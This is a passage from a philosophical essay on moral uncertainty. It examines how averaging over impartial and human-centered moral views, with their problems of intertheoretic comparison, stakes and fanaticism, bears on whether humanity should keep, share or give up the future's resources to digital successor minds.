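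MacAskill warns against applying the rule to one issue at a time, because its implications interact. The same kind of argument gives extra weight to people who are worse off, since many theories favor them and hardly any favor the better off. Humans would probably be worse off in a world of super-beneficiaries, which would strengthen the human claim. But the rule also gives people some reason to create new beings with very good lives, and so to use resources for digital minds, because some theories count such lives as a gain while others are neutral about them. The balance depends on the credence given to each of these theories and on how their units of choiceworthiness compare.

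### Duties and permissions

Many moral views don't assign numerical values to actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy its supreme principle and those that violate it, and does not hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Commonsense morality treats some wrongs as worse than others but seldom by any particular amount. People with a human-centered view of either kind may believe that humanity has a duty to preserve itself, or a right to keep what it has, without putting a number on either.

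Philosophers have found ways to represent some duties with ordinary numbers. In one example from the encyclopedia, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Then no number of lives saved could justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them could justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. A prohibition on replacing humanity could work similarly, with a large penalty for B and a low ceiling on the value of B's benefits. But the ceiling would apply only within that theory. The impartial view has no such ceiling, so for someone with credence in both, a large enough k would still make B the best option. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but then even the slightest credence in the prohibition could determine the choice.

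Some duties also concern risk itself. Someone who recklessly endangers another person may wrong him even if no harm follows. Similarly, a person might think it wrong to gamble with humanity's survival even if humanity survives. Her score for C would then depend on both what happened and how likely the arrangement was to collapse. Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it gives each outcome the same score however likely it was.

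Permissions cause a different problem. Suppose a human-centered view permits humanity either to keep all the resources or to give most of them away, as long as humanity survives. If no option can rank above a permissible one, A and C both score 1, and C beats A for any k above zero. The slightest credence in the impartial view would then oblige humanity to give up 99.99% of the future, and the human-centered view's permission to keep everything would have no effect.

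MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord face a similar objection about charity. Peter Singer argued that failing to give much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. The rule would seem too demanding if a little credence in his conclusion were enough to require giving. They answer that a theory's demandingness is already a reason to give it less credence, so treating it as an objection to the rule as well would count it twice. They add that people's reasons to benefit themselves also belong in the scores. They use an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So they suggest, very roughly, that a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to require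 giving, while someone whose credence is below 1% may keep the money.

Humanity's interest in greater wealth could likewise give A a slight advantage over C. If C scored 0.99 on the permissive view, A would have the higher expected choiceworthiness at equal credences for k below about 0.01. This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to keep the resources because people would enjoy them. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks humanity is entitled to them whether or not they would do people much good, because the permission her view grants still has no weight of its own.

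The rule is least useful to someone who ranks A above C and C above B but denies that the gaps have sizes. C's score could be anything between 0 and 1. With a score near 1, C would win at equal credences for almost any k below 10,000, and with a score of 0.0001 or less it would never be uniquely best. If she thinks it wrong to gamble with humanity at all, asking her which lottery between A and B she finds as good as C won't help. For theories that only rank options, philosophers including MacAskill have instead proposed voting methods that treat each theory's ranking as a ballot.

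## Putting the two views on one scale

Averaging over the impartial and human-centered views requires a value for k, the stakes ratio, and neither view supplies one. On the usual account, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a theory's scores only summarize how it ranks gambles, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves that ranking unchanged. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the resulting objection the arbitrary unit argument. If a theory is nothing more than its ranking, the size of its unit cannot be compared with the size of another theory's unit.

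In Greaves and Ord's example, multiplying the average view's scores by a million reversed the ranking of two populations, but a far smaller multiplier would have done the same. With equal credence in the total and average views, the smaller population ranks higher once one unit of average well-being counts for more than eight units of total well-being, and neither view determines whether it does.

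### The skeptical case

Hudson, Gracely and Broome conclude that moral theories never, or almost never, share a common unit. Broome's example is again total and average utilitarianism. If two theories so similar share no unit, total utilitarianism and a view based on attachment to humanity seem unlikely to share one.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, another pair of similar theories, raise the same difficulty. Prioritarians might value benefits to the rich as utilitarians do and give extra weight to benefits to the poor. Or they might value benefits to the poor as utilitarians do and give less weight to benefits to the rich. Both versions rank the options the same way, but they imply different amounts at stake.

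If the skeptics are right, k is undefined, and we cannot use averaging to decide how to divide the future. Gracely preferred My Favorite Theory, which needs no common unit.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that people make such comparisons all the time and seem to understand one another. Someone may say that killing animals is a far graver wrong if animals have rights than if they don't. Laura may say that she used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. A person who merely suspects that animals have rights might reasonably refuse factory-farmed chicken, which makes sense only if the possible wrong is large compared with the pleasure of the meal. Ranking wrongs from least to most serious can't explain that refusal, even if a skeptic could explain Laura's change of mind as theft moving from somewhere near jaywalking to somewhere near assault.

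This reply rebuts the claim that theories can never be compared, but it does not show that any particular pair can be. Hedden raises a different kind of objection, that when people average across theories, natural-looking comparisons can let one theory overwhelmingly outweigh another almost regardless of credence. Those comparisons could still be meaningful even if their results were unwelcome.

### Starting from what the views share

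Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested comparing theories by using the judgments they share, though Sepielli later abandoned the idea. If two theories agree about the relative sizes of the differences in value among some set of options, a person can assume that those differences are the same size on both theories and measure other differences against them. Greaves and Ord apply this method to the total view and a view on which only people alive now count. They assume that making a living person healthier has the same value on both views. Giving the same benefit to each of ten future people is then worth ten times as much on the total view and nothing on the other view.

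The linear human-centered view, which adds up human welfare and ignores everyone else's, fits this treatment well. It agrees with total utilitarianism about every choice that affects only humans, so we can give a human life the same value on both. Suppose digital minds get 120 times as much life from the same resources, so that B would contain 120 equally good successor lives for each human life in A. For each of those human lives, choosing B over A loses one life on the linear view and gains 119 on the impartial view, so k is 119. B has the higher expected choiceworthiness as long as the person's credence in the linear view is below 119/120, or about 99.2%. If digital minds were a million times as efficient, k would be about a million.

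The satiable view has less in common with total utilitarianism, since most of what matters on it is that humanity continues in security and comfort. A person could still use the value of one human life to compare the two views by asking how many lives humanity's secure survival is worth. Suppose she answers a hundred billion. If B contains the equivalent of ten trillion more good lives than A, k is 100, and C wins at equal credences. If B contains ten thousand trillion more, k is 100,000, and B wins. So k depends on how large the future could be as well as on her answer about humanity.

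Someone could also set k using a mixed view, on which humanity's survival and successors' welfare both have value and trade off at a definite rate, even with only a little credence in that view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both matter, but is sure how they would trade off if both did. It seems reasonable for him to use that rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only accomplishment does. Their other character, Beth, is certain that if both had value, no amount of one would be better than, worse than or equal to any amount of the other. It would be odd for her to find an exact rate for comparing the two simpler views. Many people who are loyal to humanity are probably more like Beth.

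### Which unit to hold fixed

Comparing two theories by their common ground gives conflicting answers when they could overlap in more than one place. Suppose someone has equal credence in a view on which a successor counts as much as a human and a view on which a human counts as much as 1,000 successors.

If she fixes the value of a human at 1, a successor is worth 1 on the equal view and 0.001 on the other, so its expected value is about 0.5 humans. If she fixes the value of a successor at 1 instead, a human is worth 1 on the equal view and 1,000 on the other, for an average of 500.5, so a successor is worth about 0.002 humans. Her credences and the two views are the same in both calculations, but the second values a successor more than 99% lower relative to a human.

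The table shows both calculations for options A and B, again with 120 successor lives in B for each human life in A. Here k compares the stakes on the equal view with those on the view that favors humans.

| Held fixed at 1 | Expected value of A, per human life | Expected value of B, per human life in A | k | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human life | 1 | 60.06 | 135 | B |
| A successor's life | 500.5 | 120 | 0.135 | A |

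The choice of unit changes k by a factor of 1,000 and reverses the recommendation. If the human-centered view were satiable, C would win at both values of k, though it would only narrowly beat A when k is 0.135.

Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much. That averages to 1.25 times your amount, so apparently you should switch. By the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is to use the amount in your own envelope as the unit, because that amount differs between the two cases. In dollars, the envelopes contain x and 2x, so each is worth 1.5x on average and switching doesn't help.

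Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to animals in Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. He imagines a choice between sparing one human some pain and sparing two elephants. Using an old and mistaken neuron count, he supposes that an elephant's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, and he is evenly split between weighting pain by brain size and counting every animal equally. In human units, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the human, but in elephant units, helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the elephants.

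Tomasik argues that factual versions of the problem have a solution and moral versions do not. Suppose someone is certain that the firing of particular neurons is what matters. She has measured it in humans and thinks two elephants are equally likely to have half as much or twice as much. She can count firings, just as the owner of the envelopes can count dollars, and on average the elephants have 1.25 times as much. When she is unsure what matters, the moral views have no common unit like dollars to count. Multiplying all the values in one of the two moral views by 1,000 reverses the answer without changing what anyone certain of that view would do.

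The distinction also affects practical research. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) considers whether the problem arises for a project by the research group Rethink Priorities on how much weight to give the welfare of different species. The worked case sets aside factual doubts about what successors feel, so only moral doubt remains.

Some researchers who compare animals' welfare with people's argue for holding the human unit fixed. People know from their own experience how bad pain is and how good joy is, and can understand the welfare of other beings only by comparison. This is a good reason when we are unsure what another being feels, but it is weaker here. An artificial mind could reason the same way from its own experience, hold the value of a successor fixed, and conclude that a human is worth about 500 of its kind. Two reasoners with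 the same credences would then disagree about how to divide the future simply because one is human.

A better approach is to ask why a human counts for more on the human-centered view. Successors' welfare might have only a thousandth of the importance that an impartial person thinks it has. The two views then agree about humans, and the human unit should stay fixed. Or successors might matter just as much as an impartial person thinks, while humanity has a further value of its own. In that case, the views agree about successors. A mother's love has this second form, because her own children can matter more to her without her thinking that other people's children matter less than a stranger would suppose. Conservatism about value, on which people have reason to keep humanity because it is already valuable, seems to have this form too. So the people who think successors matter most may also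 have the most at stake on their human-centered view. Anyone who has not decided between these two reasons does not yet have a definite k.

### Giving each view an equal say

Structural methods don't depend on what the views share. They use only the pattern of each theory's scores, which is stretched or shrunk until the theories have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed equalizing the gap between each theory's best and worst options, and compared this to giving every voter one vote regardless of how strongly they feel. In the worked case, his rule sets k at 1 by definition, so C wins for any credence in the satiable view between about 0.01% and 91%, with the rest in the impartial view.

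MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize the *variance*, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. One of their arguments is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any choice, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is the distance between its scores and those of the nearest such theory. That distance depends only on the variance. They also show that equalizing the variance gives theories equal voting power, in the sense that a tiny increase in credence in any theory does the same amount of good, as judged by that theory.

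On A, B and C, the impartial scores of 0, 1 and 0.9999 have a standard deviation of about 0.471, and the satiable scores of 1, 0 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of about 0.450. Making the two equal shrinks the impartial scores slightly and sets k at about 0.95. The linear view's scores mirror the impartial ones, so for that view k is exactly 1. A then wins if the person has more credence in the linear view, and B wins if she has more in the impartial view, as under My Favorite Theory. Giving two such opposed views equal influence removes the sensitivity to stakes that was the main reason for averaging.

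Structural methods conflict with the most natural comparisons if we treat them as accounts of how theories really compare. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, each animal worth half a human. Someone who had counted only humans and came to count animals too would presumably think that the world contained five times as much value as before, 500 units rather than 100. Equalizing the ranges keeps the world's value the same, so each human must be worth only a fifth as much. In the worked case, setting k at 1 implies that a human life on the impartial view has 1/119 of its value on the linear view. Somebody who became convinced that successors count would also have to decide that her own children mattered far less than she had thought, which is not what people mean when they say that successors count equally.

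Lockhart's rule has a further fault when people apply it separately to each decision. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, notes Sepielli's point that the rule can require a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory the person finds credible. Suppose a person divides her credence equally among three theories and faces three decisions. In each decision, acting gains 1 unit on two theories and loses 10 on the third, and the loss falls on a different theory each time. Equalizing the ranges makes the loss count for no more than either gain, so she acts every time. Over the three decisions, she gains 2 units and loses 10 on each theory.

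Applying the methods to every conceivable option instead would avoid this, but nobody can list them all. Total utilitarianism also has no best or worst option, because one can always add another happy or miserable life. Tomasik points out that if someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or that of all animals does, equalizing the ranges will probably favor selfishness, since she can move her own life much further toward its best possible state than she can everyone else's.

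### An option nobody would choose

Structural methods are also sensitive to options that everyone would reject. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine Abdullah, who runs a grant program and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table gives each theory's scores for four proposals. The last two columns show the average, with equal credence in both theories, after equalizing the ranges so that each theory's scores run from 0 to 1. The first of these columns excludes the migraine proposal, and the second includes it.

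| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count | Average without migraine research | Average with migraine research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

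Adding the migraine proposal changes what Abdullah should do, from funding the eradication of the disease to giving cash, even though the proposal is worse than both on either theory. Its very low score widens the range of the all-species theory from 10 points to 70, so the five points by which that theory favors eradication over cash count for much less. Equalizing the variance instead of the range produces the same reversal.

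The worked case has the same weakness. Suppose someone mentions option D, which would fill the universe with miserable digital minds and leave no humans. If D is nineteen times as far below A on the impartial view as B is above it, the gap between A and B becomes a twentieth of the impartial range. Equalizing the ranges then makes k for the original options 0.05, and A beats C at equal credences. Mentioning D, which nobody proposes, would have taken nearly all the resources away from happy successors.

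To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest equalizing the spread only over the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one theory without doing worse on another. The migraine proposal and option D both fall outside it, so they no longer make a difference.

The repair is only partial, because an option can be on the frontier and still have no chance of being chosen. Suppose Abdullah receives a fifth proposal, which scores 21 if all species count and −1,000 if only humans do. It is on the frontier because it has the highest score on the all-species theory. But it widens the range of the humans-only theory so much that the differences between the other proposals on that theory almost vanish. Vegan leaflets now have the highest average, 0.95. Abdullah would not fund the fifth proposal, just as he would not fund the migraine research, but it still changes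 his decision.

A similar problem arises when one option becomes two. If B could be carried out in two equally good ways and we counted each as an option, equalizing the variance would move k from 0.95 to about 1.10. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two versions of B share the weight that B had before. They defend equal variance only as a fair procedure for theories that have no common unit, not as a measure of how much is really at stake, and that is the best case for it. Someone like Beth, who finds no exchange rate between humanity's survival and successors' welfare, has reason to want a procedure that favors neither, and with the satiable view she would choose C.

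### Weaker and stronger versions of each view

The *universal scale* proposal rejects the arbitrary unit argument's assumption that a theory is no more than its ranking of options. On this view, two theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio between gaps in value, and still differ in how much everything matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with Sophie, who once believed that relationships give her friends' and family's welfare extra value and now believes that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might think that relationships never added anything, so her family matters less than she had supposed, or that she has such a relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more. The same actions are best either way, but disappointment would fit the first belief and a sense of kinship the second.

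Someone who moves from a human-centered view to the impartial one could do so in the same two ways. She might decide that being human never gave anyone's welfare extra importance, or that successors are humanity's kin and their welfare has that extra importance too. If she had counted human welfare five times as heavily as successors', the kinship version would put five times as much at stake as the first, and k would be five times as large.

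On this proposal, a person divides her credence among versions of each view and averages over all of them, rather than trying to discover a single value of k. This also changes the two-envelopes problem, because she can have credence in both reasons for favoring humans. Suppose half her credence is in the equal view. Of the other half, 99% is in the version on which successors matter less than an impartial person thinks, and 1% is in the version on which humans matter a thousand times more. A human is then worth about 6 units on average and a successor about 0.5, so a successor is worth about 0.08 humans. Without that 1%, a successor would be worth 0.5 humans.

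Strong versions of a theory therefore have great influence even with little credence. Greaves and Ord discuss a "hysterical" version, on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version, and recommend having very low credence in it. In the worked case, suppose k is 1 on the natural version of the impartial view and a million on the hysterical one, with equal total credence in the impartial and satiable views. The hysterical version then needs only about 0.9% of the impartial credence to make B the best option. A hysterical version of the human-centered view would favor A just as strongly. Both seem to deserve very little credence, but it is hard to say whether that means one in a hundred or one in a billion, and what evidence would bear on it.

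### Settling on a rate

Perhaps there is no correct rate between the theories. *Subjectivists* about the comparison think that rationality requires each person to have some rate but lets them choose among many. Greaves and Ord compare this to the view that people must have definite degrees of belief but may start from almost any. Riedener has proved a theorem that supports the idea, similar to the one that lets economists infer a person's utilities from her choices between gambles.

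A person can find her own rate by asking at what credence in the human-centered view she would be indifferent between A and B. A and B tie when k equals p/q, so if she would be indifferent at 80%, her k is 4. She should then check that rate against other decisions, because if she shrinks the unit of the impartial view to protect humanity from successors, she also shrinks it for decisions about famine relief, unless she can explain why the two cases differ.

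She may choose her rate, k, to suit the answer she already wanted. No experiment can bring a person with a k of 0.01 and another with a k of 100,000 into agreement, whereas people with different degrees of belief about a coin will tend to agree after enough tosses. Averaging would then organize their disagreement without giving either of them a reason to change her mind.

On Riedener's less permissive account, comparisons between theories are determined by what an ideal deliberation about how to act under moral uncertainty would conclude if it followed certain norms for forming beliefs. One such norm is conservatism, which requires people to revise their existing moral beliefs no more than necessary. Someone who already cares about human lives, and begins to wonder whether successors' lives count as well, should not also conclude that human lives matter 119 times less than she had thought.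 For her, conservatism supports holding the human unit fixed, without requiring any independent fact about how the theories compare. It gives less guidance to someone who starts out convinced that humanity has a special value on top of ordinary welfare. She would have to give up some existing belief whichever way she moved toward the impartial view, and conservatism does not clearly favor one way over the other.

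How precisely she needs to know the rate depends on the kind of human-centered view she holds. With equal credence in the satiable and impartial views, she can choose C as long as she is confident that k is between 0.1 and about 9,000. Many people could probably be that confident about their own values if they expected a future of moderate size. With equal credence in the linear and impartial views, her choice depends on whether k is above or below 1. In the 120-to-1 example, her choice of unit alone could put k above or below 1.

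## When the view with more at stake decides

The stakes ratio, k, depends partly on how many good lives successors could live, which might be trillions or around 10^30. On a satiable human-centered view, humanity's survival matters about as much in a vast universe as in a modest one, so k grows with the number of good successor lives. If the future is large enough, averaging over the two views can favor the impartial one almost regardless of how much credence each view gets.

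### How one theory overpowers its rivals

Greaves and Ord use the word *overpowering* for cases where a theory with low credence decides the choice because it has far more at stake. In the extreme case, someone has 0.999 credence in a theory on which all options are equally good and divides the rest equally between two other theories. She should choose exactly as if she had 0.5 credence in each of those two, because the first theory adds the same amount to every option's total.

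Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, produces less extreme cases. Greaves and Ord consider the Total View, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. Its rivals include the Average View, views on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows, and *person-affecting* views. Some person-affecting views count only people who exist by the time of the choice, and others only people who will exist whatever anyone chooses.

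Adding one person whose life is worth living but below average raises total well-being and lowers the average. If a hundred people have a well-being of 50 each and the newcomer has 20, the average falls by about 0.3. If a million people have 50 each, it falls by only 0.00003. The total rises by 20 in both cases. So whatever rate a person uses to compare the two views, the gain on the Total View outweighs the loss on the Average View once the existing population is large enough.

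Greaves and Ord's other two scenarios involve a small benefit to people alive now that raises the risk of human extinction, and a sacrifice by people alive now that would let humanity settle other planets. As the number of possible future lives grows, the case for safety or settlement grows without limit on the Total View, while the case against it on the rival views stays below a fixed limit. So if the number of possible future lives is large enough, any credence in the Total View above zero is enough to decide the choice. This holds for any exchange rate between the theories, as long as the rate does not change with population size.

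Strictly speaking, the theory that wins is often a *critical-level* view, on which a new life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold. The Total View is the version with a threshold of zero. Averaging merges all the versions a person finds credible into one, whose threshold is the average of theirs, weighted by her credence in each. With 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a version with a threshold of 50, she should act as if she had 50% credence in a version with a threshold of 10. Each new life at a level of 8 would then count as a loss, and with enough such lives, the merged view would outweigh every view that favored creating them. The successors in the worked case live good lives, so their well-being would exceed the threshold unless it were very high.

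### How large the future has to be

These results concern what happens as populations grow without limit, so Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough for the results to apply. Their calculations compare the Total View with a person-affecting view and assume that a benefit to someone alive now has the same value on both views.

For extinction risk, they suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, each living for a hundred years. That makes about 70 trillion future lives. The present generation could lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. This would save 700 million lives in expectation, at a loss of well-being equivalent to seven million lives. That loss also counts on the Total View, so the net benefit on that view is 99 times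 the loss on the person-affecting view. The Total View therefore decides the matter for anyone whose credence in it is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

They suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the galaxy. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. People alive at the start would accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The Total View then has about 100 million times as much at stake, so a credence in it of just over one in 100 million is enough to favor settlement.

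All these inputs are debatable, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Greaves and Ord mention a version with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each. By the same arithmetic, the Total View would still have about fifty times as much at stake, and a credence of roughly 2% in it would be enough for it to determine the choice.

### Applying the result to replacement

Greaves and Ord do not discuss artificial successors, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the satiable human-centered view has the equivalent of 8 billion lives at stake, about the number of people alive today, and the impartial view has the equivalent of 8 × 10¹⁵. Then k is a million.

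Option C reserves 0.01% of resources for humans. On the impartial view, those resources could have supported the equivalent of 800 billion more successor lives. On the human-centered view, they secure nine-tenths of what is at stake, or 7.2 billion lives. The loss is about 111 times the gain, so B beats C unless the person's credence in the human-centered view is at least 111 times her credence in the impartial view. If these are the only two views she takes seriously, she must be more than 99% sure of the human-centered one to choose C. Someone who is 95% sure that replacing humanity would be a terrible loss should still choose B and give successors everything.

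The table shows how the thresholds change as the number of successor lives grows, while the number of lives at stake on the human-centered view stays at 8 billion.

| Lives at stake on the impartial view | k | Credence in the human-centered view above which C beats B | Credence above which A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10¹¹ | 100 | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 8 × 10¹³ | 10,000 | 53% | 99.999% |
| 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 | 99.1% | 99.99999% |
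| 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99999999% |

Keeping everything for humans is almost never the best option in these examples. Even a person who is 99.9999% sure of the human-centered view should choose C when k is a million.

Doubts about the facts lower the stakes only in proportion to the probabilities involved. If the successors had a 10% chance of being conscious, the expected number of successor lives would fall to a tenth, and k would fall to about 100,000. B would still beat C for anyone with less than roughly 92% credence in the human-centered view.

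### When larger numbers make no difference

Methods that give each view equal influence are designed to avoid this result. They adjust the rate between the theories as the stakes grow, which violates the condition that Greaves and Ord's argument requires. If k is always 1, someone with equal credence in the two views should choose C whether there could be 8 × 10¹⁵ successors or 8 × 10³⁰. Greaves and Ord say that overpowering is much harder under such methods but can still happen under some of them.

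Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that losing sensitivity to stakes is too serious a drawback. This objection is weaker against someone like Beth, who finds no exchange rate between the two views and so doesn't think there is any difference in stakes to ignore.

The linear human-centered view is also hard to overpower, because a universe with more resources could hold more humans as well as more successors. If successors get 120 times as much life from the same resources, a universe that could hold 8 × 10¹⁵ of them could instead hold about 67 trillion humans. Doubling the resources doubles both numbers and leaves k at 119. k rises only if successors get more life from the same resources.

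However, this does not protect C. As the universe grows, the linear view outweighs the satiable one too, and the choice depends only on her relative credence in the linear and impartial views. Suppose someone has 90% credence in the satiable view, 9.95% in the linear view and 0.05% in the impartial view. Her credence in the linear view is 199 times her credence in the impartial one, which is more than 119, so in a large enough universe she should choose A. If she instead has 9% credence in the linear view and 1% in the impartial view, she should choose B. In both cases, her 90% credence in the satiable view, on which C is nearly as good as A, makes no difference.

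### Infinite stakes

A prohibition can also dominate the decision, in the opposite direction. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which strongly favors lying, and has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If we represent the prohibition by treating lies as infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion credence that replacing humanity is infinitely wrong would rule out B, however many successors it would contain.

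Jacob Ross suggested that a person could either accept such conclusions or have no more than an infinitesimal credence in theories that lead to them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. Serious philosophers have held absolutist views, and a person could imagine evidence for one, so it would be overconfident to be certain that they are all false. Accepting the conclusions also fails, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. His expected scores for lying and for staying silent would then both be minus infinity. If he also has some credence in views on which each option is infinitely good, the scores become undefined.

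In the worked case, too, someone who thinks it might be infinitely wrong to replace humanity should presumably allow that it might also be infinitely wrong to exclude successors. If those were the only possible infinite wrongs, only C would avoid both. But under a stricter prohibition, giving away 99.99% of the future already counts as replacing humanity. If they also give that version any credence, A, B and C all score minus infinity.

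One proposed repair is to subtract each option's probability of an infinitely bad result from its probability of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the largest difference. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. Someone following it would choose a near certainty of enormous suffering over a guaranteed finite paradise if the suffering came with a slightly better chance of infinite good than of infinite bad.

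Another repair uses *surreal numbers*, which let people add, subtract and compare infinite amounts. Suppose B would contain infinitely many happy successors. In ordinary infinite arithmetic, 99.99% of infinity is still infinity, so C is as good as B on the impartial view. In surreal arithmetic, C is worse by 0.01% of an infinite amount, which is itself infinite, and this loss outweighs every finite reason to protect humanity. As Baker says, the repair removes the undefined totals but lets any theory with infinite stakes override theories with finite stakes.

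MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest two ways to limit the influence of absolutist theories in particular. One is to treat them as theories that only rank options, and so to use a voting method. The other is to question how they are compared with utilitarianism. Doug could assume that absolutism and utilitarianism agree about how bad a lie is, rather than about the value of a life. Saving lives would then have the same kind of overriding importance on utilitarianism as truthfulness has on absolutism. He should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on that scale is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find this comparison less natural than the usual one but not certainly wrong.

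The equivalent assumption for replacement would be that the prohibition and the impartial view agree about how bad it is for humanity to end. The much greater value of successors' lives would then be infinite too, and even a small credence in this comparison would favor B. This would remove the prohibition's advantage and leave humans with nothing.

### Is this a reductio?

If averaging implies that someone who is 95% sure that replacing humanity would be terrible should replace it anyway, perhaps she should reject averaging. This is a *reductio*, an argument against a method on the grounds that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) says that people consider several theories partly for "democratic" reasons, and that these reasons fail if one unlikely theory determines every decision.

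Greaves and Ord accept that some overpowering results are unacceptable. For example, nobody should set cats on fire for fun because of a minute credence that doing so is enormously good. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises to use secret powers to produce any amount of good in exchange for your wallet. Because he can always promise more, he can make a promise large enough that maximizing expected value would require you to hand over the wallet. But a small probability alone doesn't make a decision foolish, since people rightly insure their homes when the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%.

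They think extinction risk and space settlement resemble insurance, for two reasons. First, the Total View, unlike the theory about cats, is a serious theory that deserves a credence of at least about 1%. Second, its advice in these cases conflicts with only mild preferences, since most people already think extinction would be very bad and don't strongly object to settling space.

Only the first of these reasons applies to replacement. The impartial view has many serious defenders, and someone with 5% credence in it is not relying on a far-fetched possibility. But B conflicts with one of the strongest moral convictions many people have. Greaves and Ord's defense is therefore weaker here than in the cases they designed it for.

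In this respect, B is closer to what they call the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. The Total View implies the original Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. On the effective version, a person should *choose* as if that were true even if she thinks it is probably false. Strictly, averaging implies only a weaker version, about lives barely above her averaged critical level. The difference is slight if most of her credence in critical-level views is in the Total View.

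This also affects what kind of successors she should want. Suppose designers could replace each flourishing mind in B with 10,000 minds that each have a thousandth of its well-being. Total well-being would be ten times as high, so if her critical level were zero, averaging would lead her to prefer the barely contented minds. Someone drawn to the impartial view because successors might have wonderful lives could end up creating beings whose lives are hardly worth living.

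Greaves and Ord defend the method by saying that the effective conclusion is easier to accept than the original. On most rival theories, the smaller, happier population is only modestly better, while on the Total View the larger one can be vastly better, so choosing the larger one could be a reasonable hedge. They still think the effective conclusion could be good evidence against applying the method to extreme cases, and that rejecting the method altogether is not unreasonable.

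Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that something should be set aside for existing humans, though they don't derive this from any particular method. When k is a million, averaging gives the same result only if the person is nearly certain of the human-centered view.

### The insect parallel

*insects are not moderately important* argues that insect suffering is either the most important issue in the world or not an issue at all. There are so many insects that it would be a strange coincidence if each one mattered just enough to make their total suffering important but not overwhelming.

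Suppose there are 10¹⁸ insects and each one's suffering counts a millionth as much as a human's. Together they count as much as a trillion humans. Someone with 1% credence that insects matter at all should then give them as much weight as ten billion humans, more than are alive today. Some people conclude that they have badly neglected insects. Others conclude that something is wrong with adding up tiny weights, often without being able to say what.

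With the satiable view, C is best over such a wide range of k that a moderate verdict does not need fine-tuning. This answers the argument's further suggestion that k would fall in that range only by coincidence. Still, a person can't count on k being in that range if the number of successors could plausibly be anywhere from billions to 10³⁰.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

One natural reaction is to limit how much very small chances of very large gains can count. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates a drawback of doing so. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. You accept every swap. After 50,000 of them, you have less than one chance in 10²¹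 of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night. A limit would prevent this only by having you refuse at least one swap, even though each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%.

Every theory of risky choices must have one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory accepts all the swaps. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing a swap to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of the reward, however much larger the reward is. A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. So avoiding fanaticism means accepting either timidity or non-transitivity.

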